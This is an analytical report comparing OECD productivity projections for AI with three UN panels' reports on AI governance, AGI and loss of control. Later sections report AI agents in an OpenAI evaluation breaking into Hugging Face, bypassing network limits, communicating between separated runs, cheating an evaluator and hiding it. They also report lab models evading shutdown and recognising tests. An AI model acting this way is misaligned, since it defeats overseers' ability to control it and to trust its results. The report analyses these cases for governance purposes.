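A task counts as exposed if AI lets someone do it at least 50% faster. Outside researchers applied this test to the tasks in a US database of occupations. Baseline exposure covers what the language models of 2023 could do alone, and expanded exposure adds software built around them. Although a task must speed up by at least 50% to count, it is then assigned a gain of only 30%. The gain is set lower on purpose to allow for the difference between a trial and an ordinary office.

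Adoption means regular use of AI in a firm's core business, such as producing its goods or services. In 2024, about 4% of US firms used AI this way, compared with 9% that used it for anything at all. The OECD assumes that adoption will follow the S-shaped path of an earlier technology, slow at first, then fast, then level. Ten years after a user-friendly version appeared, electricity had reached 23% of US firms, and computers and the internet about 40%. Mobile phones, which the OECD added later as a faster case, had reached 60%, but that figure counts people, not firms, and buying a phone is much easier than reorganising a firm around AI.

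In finance, where about 48% of tasks have baseline exposure, adoption by 23% of firms gives a gain of 0.30 × 0.48 × 0.23, or 3.3% over ten years. In construction, where exposure is perhaps 15%, the gain is 1%.

To estimate the effect on the whole economy, the economists first add up the sector gains, weighting each by the sector's share of national output. They then run the results through a model of how sectors buy from one another and how prices respond, which can lower the total. If lawyers become much more productive but clients don't want many more contracts, legal fees fall and law becomes a smaller part of the economy, so its gains count for less. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease. In a seminar presentation of the work, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) gave the example of American computer and electronics manufacturing, whose productivity rose by around 800% between 1995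 and 2007 while its share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

### The United States, slow and fast

The presentation gives the task gain and the adoption rates for the United States. The share of tasks exposed to AI across the whole economy, calculated backwards from the published results, is about 36% in the slow case and 50% in the fast one.

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption, expanded capabilities |
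|---|---|---|
| Gain on an affected task | 30% | 30% |
| Share of tasks exposed (inferred) | 36% | 50% |
| Share of firms using AI after ten years | 23% | 40% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Output per worker per year, in percentage points | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The last row multiplies the annual gain by 1.5 because firms that become more productive usually invest in more equipment, which further raises output per worker. The OECD publishes these gains as rounded ranges of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 for output per worker.

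Adoption accounts for more of the gap between the slow and fast cases than exposure does. Raising adoption alone from 23% to 40% would lift the ten-year gain from 2.5% to 4.3%, while raising exposure alone would lift it to 3.5%. The published range does not reflect uncertainty about the task gain, which is 30% in both cases but is probably the least certain of the three inputs. Using a task gain of 14% in the slow case and 56% in the fast one would widen the range from 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year to roughly 0.1–1.1.

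The 2024 paper also tested some more unusual cases. In one, the gain on an affected task is 100% in the three most exposed sectors and 14% everywhere else, while demand hardly responds to lower prices, and workers and capital can't move between sectors. In another, AI is combined with robots and affects physical tasks too. The economists found that gains spread across many sectors, as in the robot case, benefit the economy more than gains confined to a few.

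### The G7 and beyond

*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the other G7 economies. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) covered every OECD and G20 country and added international trade to the analysis.

| AI's contribution per year, in percentage points | Slow | Medium | Fast |
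|---|---|---|---|
| G7, output per worker (2025) | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| OECD countries, real income per person (2026) | 0.03 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.95 | 0.2 to 1.2 |

Within the G7, the projected boost to annual growth in output per worker is largest in the United States and Britain, at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points across the three scenarios, and smallest in Italy and Japan, at 0.2 to 0.8. Finance, professional services and other highly exposed sectors make up about a quarter of the American economy but around 15% of the Italian or Japanese. An extra 1.3 points a year would leave output per worker about 14% higher after a decade. That would roughly match the contribution of computers and the internet in the United States between 1995 and 2005, which economists put at 1 to 1.5 points a year.

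The OECD's best case for the United States rose from 0.9 points a year in 2024 to 1.3 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from adding the spread of mobile phones as a model for AI adoption, which raised the assumed share of firms using AI from 40% to 60%. The calculation does not assume that AI itself had improved. With the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives 9% over ten years, or 1.3 points a year for output per worker.

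The OECD has since included these estimates in its general economic advice. Its *Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness 2026* gives slow, medium and fast figures for seven high-income economies. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) introduces these figures with a warning that all such predictions depend heavily on their assumptions.

The 2026 paper differs from the earlier ones in two ways that affect comparisons. It counts only gains from further adoption, excluding those firms have already made. It also measures income per person, which depends partly on foreign trade. A country that doesn't use AI can still gain from cheaper imports, but it loses sales to foreign competitors that do use it. Filippucci and colleagues tested this by removing AI adoption from one country at a time in their model. The median OECD country then gained only about 0.03 points a year, because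 lost competitiveness cancelled nearly all the benefit from cheaper imports.

Adoption also explains most of the differences between countries' projected gains. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even those with the least to gain would see annual growth in output per worker rise by about 0.7 percentage points, instead of 0.1. But the adoption data are the weakest in the analysis. The economists have comparable surveys for the EU, the United States, Canada, Israel and a few other countries, and predict adoption elsewhere from digital infrastructure, skills and innovation. For India, this method gives a current adoption rate of 0.04%. Other surveys put adoption in India and China about 50% above the US level, so the economists also try a rate of 9.3%. The gains of 0.4 to 1 percentage points a year that they report for both countries depend on this higher rate.

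The outlook is less favourable for poorer countries. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), another OECD paper, points to their small knowledge-intensive sectors, weak digital infrastructure, low education levels and lack of finance. Trade may help some of them. In the 2026 paper's most generous case, where firms learn about AI from foreign suppliers, Mexico's gain triples because it imports so much from the United States. But that case assumes learning about six times as strong as patent evidence suggests.

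### UN agencies and the IMF

The International Labour Organization's (ILO) index of May 2025 scores each occupation's exposure to generative AI by how many of its tasks the technology could perform. About one worker in four worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure, and 3.3% are in the most exposed group, which consists largely of clerical jobs. The share with some exposure is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. The index doesn't include an adoption rate or a timeframe, so it can't be used to estimate how many people will lose their jobs or when. The ILO expects AI to change most exposed jobs rather than eliminate them.

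UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) projected in April 2025 that the world market for AI would grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033, a 25-fold increase, or 38% a year. The projection has no range, and it measures sales rather than economic benefit. A hospital that spends $1 million on AI adds $1 million to the market whether or not it treats more patients.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which formally belongs to the UN system, comes closest to the OECD's approach. In an April 2025 working paper, its economists modelled the world economy using each country's exposure to AI, readiness to use it, and access to data and technology. They found that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries, and that better preparation in poor countries would narrow the gap but probably not close it. According to another IMF paper from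 the same month, AI could narrow wage gaps within a country by displacing some highly paid workers, but widen wealth gaps because highly paid people tend to own shares and other assets that gain from automation.

The ILO's 25% is a share of workers worldwide, while the OECD's 36% is a share of tasks in the American economy. Both describe exposure, but they define it differently. UNCTAD's estimates, in trillions, can't be compared with either. The OECD and IMF both find that rich countries are likely to gain more, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both models start from the fact that rich countries have more office work and are better prepared.

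### What the models leave out

In this formula, the total productivity gain cannot exceed the gain per task, whatever the exposure or adoption rate. If every task in the economy were exposed and every firm used AI, a 30% gain on each task would raise productivity by 30% over ten years, or about 2.7% a year, which would be extraordinary by recent standards.

AI that works alone would bring a larger gain. With a 30% gain, an accountant finishes a ten-hour job in about seven hours and 40 minutes. If AI did the whole job and she spent an hour checking it, her output per hour would be ten times as high. The formula adds up sector gains, which works well when they are small, but gains that large would change prices and shift workers between sectors so much that the sum would be a poor guide.

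The OECD model also keeps the share of people in work constant. Filippucci and colleagues justify this by arguing that displaced workers have time to find other jobs over the model's ten-year horizon. The assumption rules out mass unemployment in the results, whatever the inputs. The consultancy Oxford Economics treats mass unemployment as a separate possibility. *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026) describes one future in which AI helps workers and creates new roles, and another in which it raises output at the expense of employment. The two could produce similar growth but place very different demands on a finance ministry, which collects much of its revenue from taxes on wages.

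The OECD's model also leaves out AI that does research. In the model, AI makes existing work more efficient once, and the gain ends when adoption levels off. If AI also sped up invention, productivity could keep rising. The economists concede in their presentation that sustained long-run growth depends critically on this. The 2026 paper mentions manipulative algorithms and AI-enabled cyberattacks as possible losses but doesn't quantify them, and its calculation doesn't include the possibility of a catastrophe.

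None of these projections models AGI. The OECD's 2026 paper cites theoretical work in which AGI makes growth much faster and keeps it accelerating, then sets it aside, noting in a footnote that the OECD's capability indicators put current AI far below human level. In December 2023, the IMF's magazine published scenarios by an outside economist, Anton Korinek, in which AGI arrives in 20 years in one and five in another, but these are not IMF projections.

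### Adoption and performance in 2026

Recent adoption has been faster than the OECD's medium scenario requires. AI use among businesses rose by about 50% between 2024 and 2025 in both the EU and the United States. Filippucci and colleagues calculate that if adoption continued on such a path, it would reach about 60% in ten years, as in their fast case. They still prefer the medium case because using AI in core business takes investment in data, skills and reorganisation. They also cite a 2025 study finding that many firms try AI but few get beyond pilot projects. Both points are reasonable, and one year of growth at the start of an S-curve is weak evidence of where adoption will level off.

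The exposure ratings are more out of date. They describe the language models of 2023, with or without extra software, whereas by November 2026 the best system could finish software tasks that take a person about a week. Newer systems have probably made many more tasks exposed and increased the gain on some of them. But the evidence on task gains is mixed. Recent studies of legal work found gains of 34% to 140%, while the trial of experienced programmers mentioned earlier found that AI slowed them down.

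National statistics don't yet show clearly whether AI is raising productivity. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* suggests that recent figures may partly reflect AI, but reports that economists have struggled to find clear signs of it. Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* holds that sustained gains have not yet appeared in aggregate data, and The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* takes a similar view. The economist Alex Imas agreed until March 2026, when he changed his mind after a large upward revision to the data. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he interprets the revised data as showing signs of AI.

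The OECD's formula helps to explain the disagreement. If core use of AI in the United States rose from 4% to 6% of firms in a year, the formula would give extra productivity growth of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Productivity figures often change by more than that from year to year or when statisticians revise them. A weak sign of AI's effect in the 2026 figures would therefore be compatible with the OECD's projections and with much higher or lower ones.

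### The case for a narrow model

The OECD's economists can defend their approach by pointing out that they base each input on measurements from experiments with workers, ratings of tasks or the spread of earlier technologies. A critic who thinks 40% adoption is too low can put in 70% and see what changes. A model of AGI would need numbers for which there is no comparable evidence, such as how much of a scientist's work AI could take over or how quickly wages would fall, so its results would mostly reflect the modeller's guesses. The economists say they aim to estimate what AI might contribute under stated assumptions, "not to forecast overall income growth".

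This is a good defence of the estimates for the next few years. It is weaker for the end of the decade they cover, because the model keeps the task gain at 30% throughout, although that gain was measured on 2023 tools and may not hold for their successors in 2034. The footnote on AGI has the same weakness, since its conclusion about the next ten years is based on an assessment of current AI.

The OECD's publications on AI capability are hard to reconcile. In February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues concluded that AI could plausibly match people on most cognitive abilities by 2030. *AI Meets Trade*, published the following month, assumes the language models of 2023 with better software, even in its fast scenario. In terms of capability, all three of its scenarios are closest to Progress Stalls. "Fast" describes how quickly firms adopt the technology, so a minister who reads it as the OECD's upper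 limit for AI will be misled.

Leaving out an unlikely future can also change an average greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 90% chance of adding 0.9 percentage points a year to growth and a 10% chance of adding 10 points. The expected contribution is 1.8 points, and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case. A treasury shouldn't base its budget on that average, since neither outcome is close to it. But it would have reason to plan how to raise revenue if wages collapsed while output soared.

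The OECD could partly do this without claiming to predict AGI. In 2024 its economists modelled a task gain of 100% in a few sectors and a combination of AI with robots, both as illustrations. They could model each of the four capability scenarios in the same way, varying the task gain and exposure, and let employment fall in the fastest scenario. The results for Progress Accelerates would be rough, but they would show which taxes and benefits depend most on employment.

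## UN advisory reports agreed by a panel

The OECD's economists set AGI aside in a footnote, but three expert panels linked to the UN have written about AI that people might be unable to control. Each panel had a different task and had to agree on one text.

| Panel | Convened by | Members | Task | Main texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level Advisory Body on AI | UN Secretary-General | 39 | Recommend how to govern AI internationally | December 2023, September 2024 |
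| High-Level Expert Panel on AGI | Former presidents of the General Assembly | 9 | Advise on the transition to AGI | May 2025 |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly | 40 | Assess the evidence on non-military AI without prescribing policy | July and September 2026 |

### How the Advisory Body worked

Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Advisory Body for 12 months from 26 October 2023. According to the UN, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on extreme risks from AI, and Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden. Members served in a personal capacity.

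The interim report came out in December 2023, less than two months after the first meeting. It set out five principles, such as governing AI inclusively and in line with human rights, and seven functions for international institutions. The functions ran from the easiest to set up, such as assessing the science, to the hardest, enforcing binding rules. GPD's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), an analysis by a civil society group that had supported the members' work, notes that the principles stayed the same in the final report. By September 2024, seven concrete proposals had replaced the functions, and none of the proposed bodies could enforce anything.

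Members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. Its slides also list more than 40 working-group meetings, 18 "deep dives" on single subjects, and more than 50 consultations with over 2,000 people. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* also reports more than 50 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. The Pulse Check of AI experts was part of the same effort. Consulting this widely helps a panel find what it has missed, but also gives the drafters many more requests to fit in.

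The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI calls its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, a "majority consensus". The phrase combines two rules, since a majority can outvote a minority, whereas consensus normally means that nobody objects strongly enough to block the text. Members did not have to endorse every point. They affirmed only their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" was presumably meant to be "unanimous". This disclaimer makes it easier for 39 people to put their names to one report. But the Advisory Body published no votes or dissents, so readers cannot tell which points had every member's support.

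### What *Governing AI for Humanity* proposes

The report contains little about what AI will be able to do. It has no scenarios and no date for AGI, and its two expert polls covered only the next 18 months and the next three years.

Its treatment of risk is more original. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI considered a complete list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand" and sorted risks by who or what could suffer:

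- individuals, for example through manipulation, surveillance or dangerous medical errors
- politics and society, through discrimination, disinformation or armed conflict
- the economy, through concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology or financial instability
- the environment, through heavy use of energy, water and minerals

Most other lists sort risks by cause, such as misuse or accidents. Sorting them by who is harmed helps a ministry responsible for, say, children or migrants find the risks that concern it. It also made agreement easier, because panel members who disagreed about how an AI system might cause a disaster could still agree on who would be hurt. But it gives little guidance on prevention. An AI agent that shut down a power grid would belong under individuals, society and the economy, and a government could not tell from those headings whether to regulate the developer,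 the grid operator or the person who instructed the agent.

The report names three gaps in international governance. Many countries have no part in making the rules (the representation gap), initiatives overlap or conflict (the coordination gap), and nobody makes sure governments and companies keep their promises (the implementation gap).

The best-known evidence is for the representation gap. The Advisory Body examined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles and the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The sample exaggerates the exclusion, though the exclusion is real. One of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 countries could have joined all seven. The sample also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of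 AI, which all of that agency's member states had adopted. In July 2026 the Scientific Panel credited the figure to UN Trade and Development and wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", without mentioning that the figure came from a sample of seven initiatives.

The seven recommendations mostly match the gaps:

- an international scientific panel to report regularly on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks
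- a policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year and open to all governments
- an exchange where standards bodies, companies and governments compare AI standards
- a network of centres to train officials and researchers
- a global fund to give poorer countries access to computing power, data and models
- a framework for governing the data used to train AI
- a small AI office in the UN secretariat to hold the rest together

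Members also considered recommending an international AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but decided against it for the time being. They thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, but didn't say how serious the risks would have to be or who would decide. ESPAS's paper on AI leaves the same question open. Leaving the threshold open may have been the only wording everyone on the UN panel could accept, since its members included both a Google executive and a funder of research on extreme risks.

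### The former presidents' panel on AGI

An expert panel wrote *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, published on 28 May 2025, for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. The report is less official than it looks, because reports to the Council are not binding. According to dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, the Council dates from 1992 and consists of all former presidents of the Assembly. dw2 compares it to Britain's House of Lords, which overstates its power, because the Lords can amend and delay laws. The former presidents have no vote in the Assembly, and governments do not instruct them, but their experience and contacts give them some influence.

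The press often attributed a panel's warning to the United Nations itself, as in NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action*.

The panel's chair was Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a futures research network. The panel's other members included Tallinn, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lan Xue, a Chinese scholar of technology policy. Glenn (2025), in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, describes a book for which he put 22 questions to 55 AGI experts and assessed 40 possible regulations and five models of governance. Given its chair and title, the panel was unlikely to spend long on whether AGI deserved the Assembly's attention.

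UNCPGA (2025), cited by the initials of the former presidents' Council, defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on most cognitive tasks. It acknowledges disagreement about when to expect AGI, but reports that all the panel's experts thought it could well arrive within this decade. Here it cites sources including METR's study of time horizons, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired, and a paper on whether automating AI research would cause explosive improvement in software. These sources support the claim that progress is fast, but none shows that AGI will arrive by 2030, since METR measured mainly software tasks and explosive software improvement is still a hypothesis.

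The panel expects large benefits from AGI, including faster research on public health, but warns that it could help people build weapons of mass destruction, make critical infrastructure vulnerable and concentrate power. The panel also describes AGI systems that pursue their own goals and overpower humans, and stresses that early signs of such behaviour have appeared in existing models.

The proposals follow from this. The panel asked for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI, which would consider four measures:

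- a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments early
- an international system to certify that AGI is secure and trustworthy
- a framework convention, meaning a treaty that sets general goals and leaves details to later protocols
- a study of whether the UN needs an agency for AGI, perhaps similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency

The convention would include red lines on AGI development, so the panel went much further than the Advisory Body had eight months earlier. The panel argues that AGI's risks would be global wherever a company built it, so national rules and company policies would not be enough (UNCPGA, 2025). That supports international action, but not necessarily a UN agency. A treaty among the few countries able to train the most advanced models could come sooner and cover most of the danger, but it would exclude the other countries that would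 bear the consequences.

The claim about timing may never get a fair test, because the result depends on how AGI is defined. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an update for the same Council, divides AGI into three stages. The earliest covers systems that equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, a much lower bar than doing so in most cognitive tasks. Depending on which stage they use, one person could judge the forecast correct in 2027 while another still considers it unmet in 2035.

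### The Scientific Panel and its first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the only one of the three that UN member states created themselves, through a General Assembly resolution in August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms. They come from 37 countries, with at most two from any one country. Eight are from Africa, two from the United States and two from China. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

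Under its mandate, the Panel's reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and they must not cover military AI. The first report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and discusses chemical and biological misuse by private actors only.

The members had about three months to write the report. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies and three drafters from the United Nations University helped, and the drafters answered to the Panel on substance. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or other support.

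The report shows signs of haste, including inconsistent figures for new jobs. Its executive summary states that more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while its economics chapter states that roughly 60% of American employment is in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the report preliminary, and its *Preliminary Report* page states that the next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

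The findings on present capabilities include results from two tests and from Mozilla's use of AI. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On a test that requires AI agents to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the best result rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. After Mozilla began using advanced models to look for flaws in its Firefox browser, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

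The Panel is much vaguer about the future. It describes three stages but gives no dates or probabilities, so the sequence can't be scored. In the short term, it expects reasoning models and early agents to become common, which had largely happened by July 2026. In the medium term, it expects networks of agents, AI-guided robots and "world models", which can simulate the consequences of an action before it is taken. In the long term, it expects agents that organise and improve themselves, along with an "exponential acceleration of the technology".

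The Panel noted that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. It expected that, at this rate, AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By November, the best estimate was that AI could complete tasks that take programmers about a working week.

The argument about loss of control begins with AI agents, which increasingly act without a person approving each decision. People therefore depend on tests carried out beforehand, which work only if a system behaves the same way in use. But some models can recognise a test, and in laboratory experiments models have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A model could therefore pass its safety tests and behave differently afterwards. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress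 and leave even less time to fix the problem.

Each step is supported by evidence, but much depends on how far laboratory behaviour carries over to ordinary use. Testing a model in a scenario where shutdown conflicts with its task shows what the model can do, but less about how often it would do so in an office. The Panel could have discussed this in its section on evidence gaps, which lists areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The list includes jobs, productivity, biological misuse and the environment but not loss of control, although the Panel describes the list as examples only.

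### How the Scientific Panel handles disagreement

Part of the Panel's task is to record where scientists disagree. Its disclaimer is nearly the same as the Advisory Body's, but refers to a "broad consensus" instead of a majority one. Both contain the odd phrase "broad, but not unilateral". Amandeep Gill, whose office supported the Advisory Body when he was the UN's technology envoy, now coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so someone probably copied the wording.

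The economic chapter reports a forecast that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, other forecasts that it will raise output by 5% to 7%, and a full-automation scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also compares two employment studies. One found a relative decline of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, while the other found almost no effect in Danish data. The Panel concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That is plausible, but the studies also covered different groups of workers, which could explain some of the gap.

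The chapter is less careful with its central estimate, a median of 1.2% a year for the United States by 2030. The main text describes this as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote describes it as total productivity growth. The main text's definition would put AI's contribution above even the OECD's fastest case for the United States, while the footnote's would make it much smaller.

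The July report warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" but gives no comparable account of how many experts accept or reject this.

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the subject in a short brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief covers the agents that had broken into Hugging Face from an OpenAI evaluation. According to the brief, agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating. No human directed the individual steps.

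In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio lists three conditions that researchers have long said are needed for people to lose control of an AI system. The system must have a goal that conflicts with what people intended, be capable enough to pursue it, and operate where nothing stops it. He argues that all three were present outside the laboratory in the summer of 2026. The Panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about basic cybersecurity, which OpenAI had neglected. It is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. If so, better network security would help only until agents learned to plan around it.

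In the brief, loss of control means that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts by itself. This definition is broad enough to include a case where people lose control of an agent for a weekend, then recover it with no lasting harm. The Panel deals with severe loss of control separately and doesn't estimate its probability or timing. Experts who think extinction is far-fetched can therefore accept most of the brief.

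It also records the dispute that was missing in July. Some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, others dismiss such scenarios as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists, according to the passage quoted in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). The wording is honest but doesn't show how the panel divides, which could be 20 members on each side or 38 against two.

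### Reception

News coverage of the July report focused on the danger. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) fairly summarised one of the Panel's warnings in its headline. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio warned that science could not guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm, while Ressa put more weight on the benefits humanity would fail to realise. Guterres, who was free to prescribe policy as the Panel was not, told governments, "Do not wait" (UN, 2026).

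Critics mostly questioned whether the Panel was as neutral as it claimed. Before the report appeared, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, had argued that such a body must balance governments' desire for assessments that take account of political realities with scientists' need for freedom from political influence. A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had left unclear how it understood, secured and demonstrated its independence. The report says members have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, but a member's income, research grants and friendships can influence a text without anyone giving an order.

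In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Such ties would not show that a particular finding was wrong, but readers need to know about them, and a list of the secretariat's donors is not enough.

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects to the Panel's definition of AI, which describes machines that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio traces this to earlier definitions by the OECD and the EU, and thinks the Panel has moved further in the same direction. He also points out that the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

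Tucker, Dignum and Ericson raised a similar objection in October. They argue that OpenAI's agents did what the company had built them to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving the agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing the rules weakly. They think the brief presents corporate misconduct as a technical mystery, and they want governments to rely on liability law. They also object to passages that describe agents as "willingly" taking risks for the benefit of the group, because the text a model produces is poor evidence of a motive.

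The brief's critics are right about the language, and its disclaimer about words such as "goal" and "cheat" doesn't excuse every use of them. But liability and alignment research are not alternatives. A court deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care would want to know whether its training methods were likely to produce such behaviour, which is partly a question for alignment researchers. The brief does discuss liability, and its critics would have to answer its point that the losses could be too large for any one company to pay.

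### Three passages on loss of control

In September 2024, the Advisory Body wrote that nobody understood AI well enough to "fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". A chatbot that invents a legal case would be an example of this lack of understanding. Eight months later, the AGI panel wrote that AGI's course could become uncontrollable, possibly with no way back to "a state of reliable human oversight". In July 2026, the Scientific Panel concluded that as systems gain more freedom to act, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly". Its claim concerns existing systems and doesn't assume that the loss would be permanent.

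The need for consensus only partly explains why some of these reports express more alarm than others. It fits the AGI panel, whose nine members had similar concerns and could agree on strong wording. But the Advisory Body and the Scientific Panel were almost the same size, drew members from all regions and published almost the same disclaimer, yet the Scientific Panel expressed much more alarm in its text.

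Membership is a more plausible explanation for the difference between the reports. Bengio sat on the AGI panel and co-chairs the Scientific Panel, and the July report cites his *International AI Safety Report* seven times. Nearly all the Scientific Panel's members are researchers, whereas the Advisory Body also had officials, executives and lawyers. Tallinn is a counterexample. He was on both the Advisory Body, whose report hardly discusses extinction, and the AGI panel, whose report within a year treated it as a serious possibility. He may have had more influence as one of nine members of the AGI panel than as one of 39 on the Advisory Body, but the two groups were also answering different questions.

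Each panel's mandate best explains what its report contains. Guterres asked the Advisory Body how to govern AI, and it cited the limits of human understanding as a reason to create institutions. The former presidents asked about AGI, so their panel concentrated on what would happen once AGI existed. The Scientific Panel had to assess evidence, so it cites experiments and avoids probabilities. The resolution kept it from discussing autonomous weapons, which the other two panels were free to discuss and did.

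The Scientific Panel, which may not prescribe policy, still calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI companies, governments and scientists. The Advisory Body wanted a UN office, and the AGI panel considered the UN exceptionally well qualified to lead. All three may be right, since no other organisation includes nearly every country, but a panel that owes its existence to the UN is unlikely to recommend a different host.

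The mandate also cannot explain why the Scientific Panel's tone changed between July and September 2026, since its members, task and rules stayed the same. In July the Panel wrote that existing oversight could not adequately manage the risk of losing control. Its September press release said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Some of the difference is due to the September brief's narrower subject, but the Panel had also seen agents break into another company's systems. The Advisory Body finished its work before most of the research on models that recognise when they are being tested, and almost two years before the break-in. If the same 39 people had written their report in September 2026, they would probably still have recommended institutions, but they might have returned to the idea of an agency with enforcement powers.

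## Do the reports favour benefits and governance gaps over catastrophe?

The reports only partly fit their common description, which is that they dwell on AI's benefits and on gaps in governance and pay little attention to catastrophe. Most of the main reports mention catastrophe or loss of control, and the latest UN report discusses the subject at some length. But none of them estimates how likely a catastrophe is, and most of their recommendations on it are vague.

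### Five questions about six reports

The table compares two reports each from the OECD, the EU and the UN. It omits the former presidents' report on AGI because any report on that subject would almost certainly discuss loss of control. The wording for the OECD's 2024 priorities comes from the web summary.

| Report | Equal space for benefits and risks? | Loss of control? | Extinction or mass death? | Probability? | Recommendation? |
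|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, priorities, 2024 | Yes, ten of each | Partly: objectives are hard to "fully align with human intent" | "possible catastrophic consequences" | No | Fund research on "alignment with human values" |
| OECD, scenarios, 2026 | Neither, it covers abilities | Not in its description of superintelligence | Not in the scenarios | No | No, it leaves policy to readers |
| European Commission, foresight report, 2025 | No, mostly competitiveness and dependence | Partly: "misalignment" in advanced models | AI-assisted bioweapons | No | Assess and reduce misalignment, take precautions on superintelligence |
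| ESPAS, AI by 2040 | No, mostly competitiveness and dependence | Yes, once AI exceeds the brightest humans | Existential risk to humanity | No | Cooperate to explore the risks and advantages of superintelligence |
| UN High-level Advisory Body, 2024 | No, mostly governance | Partly: nobody can "fully control its outputs" | Armed conflict, little on extinction | No, only shares of experts who are concerned | A scientific panel, but no enforcement agency yet |
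| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | Balanced evidence, not equal space | Yes: reliable methods of control "are lacking" | "catastrophic outcomes" | No | May not prescribe policy, but describes better tests and monitoring |

Only the OECD's priorities treat benefits and risks symmetrically, and the symmetry is superficial. The web summary has about 420 words on the ten benefits and 470 on the ten risks, but it mentions the possibility of catastrophe only in a three-word phrase at the end of the entry on misaligned objectives. AGI appears by name only among the benefits, where the OECD mentions a speculative tenfold rise in world output.

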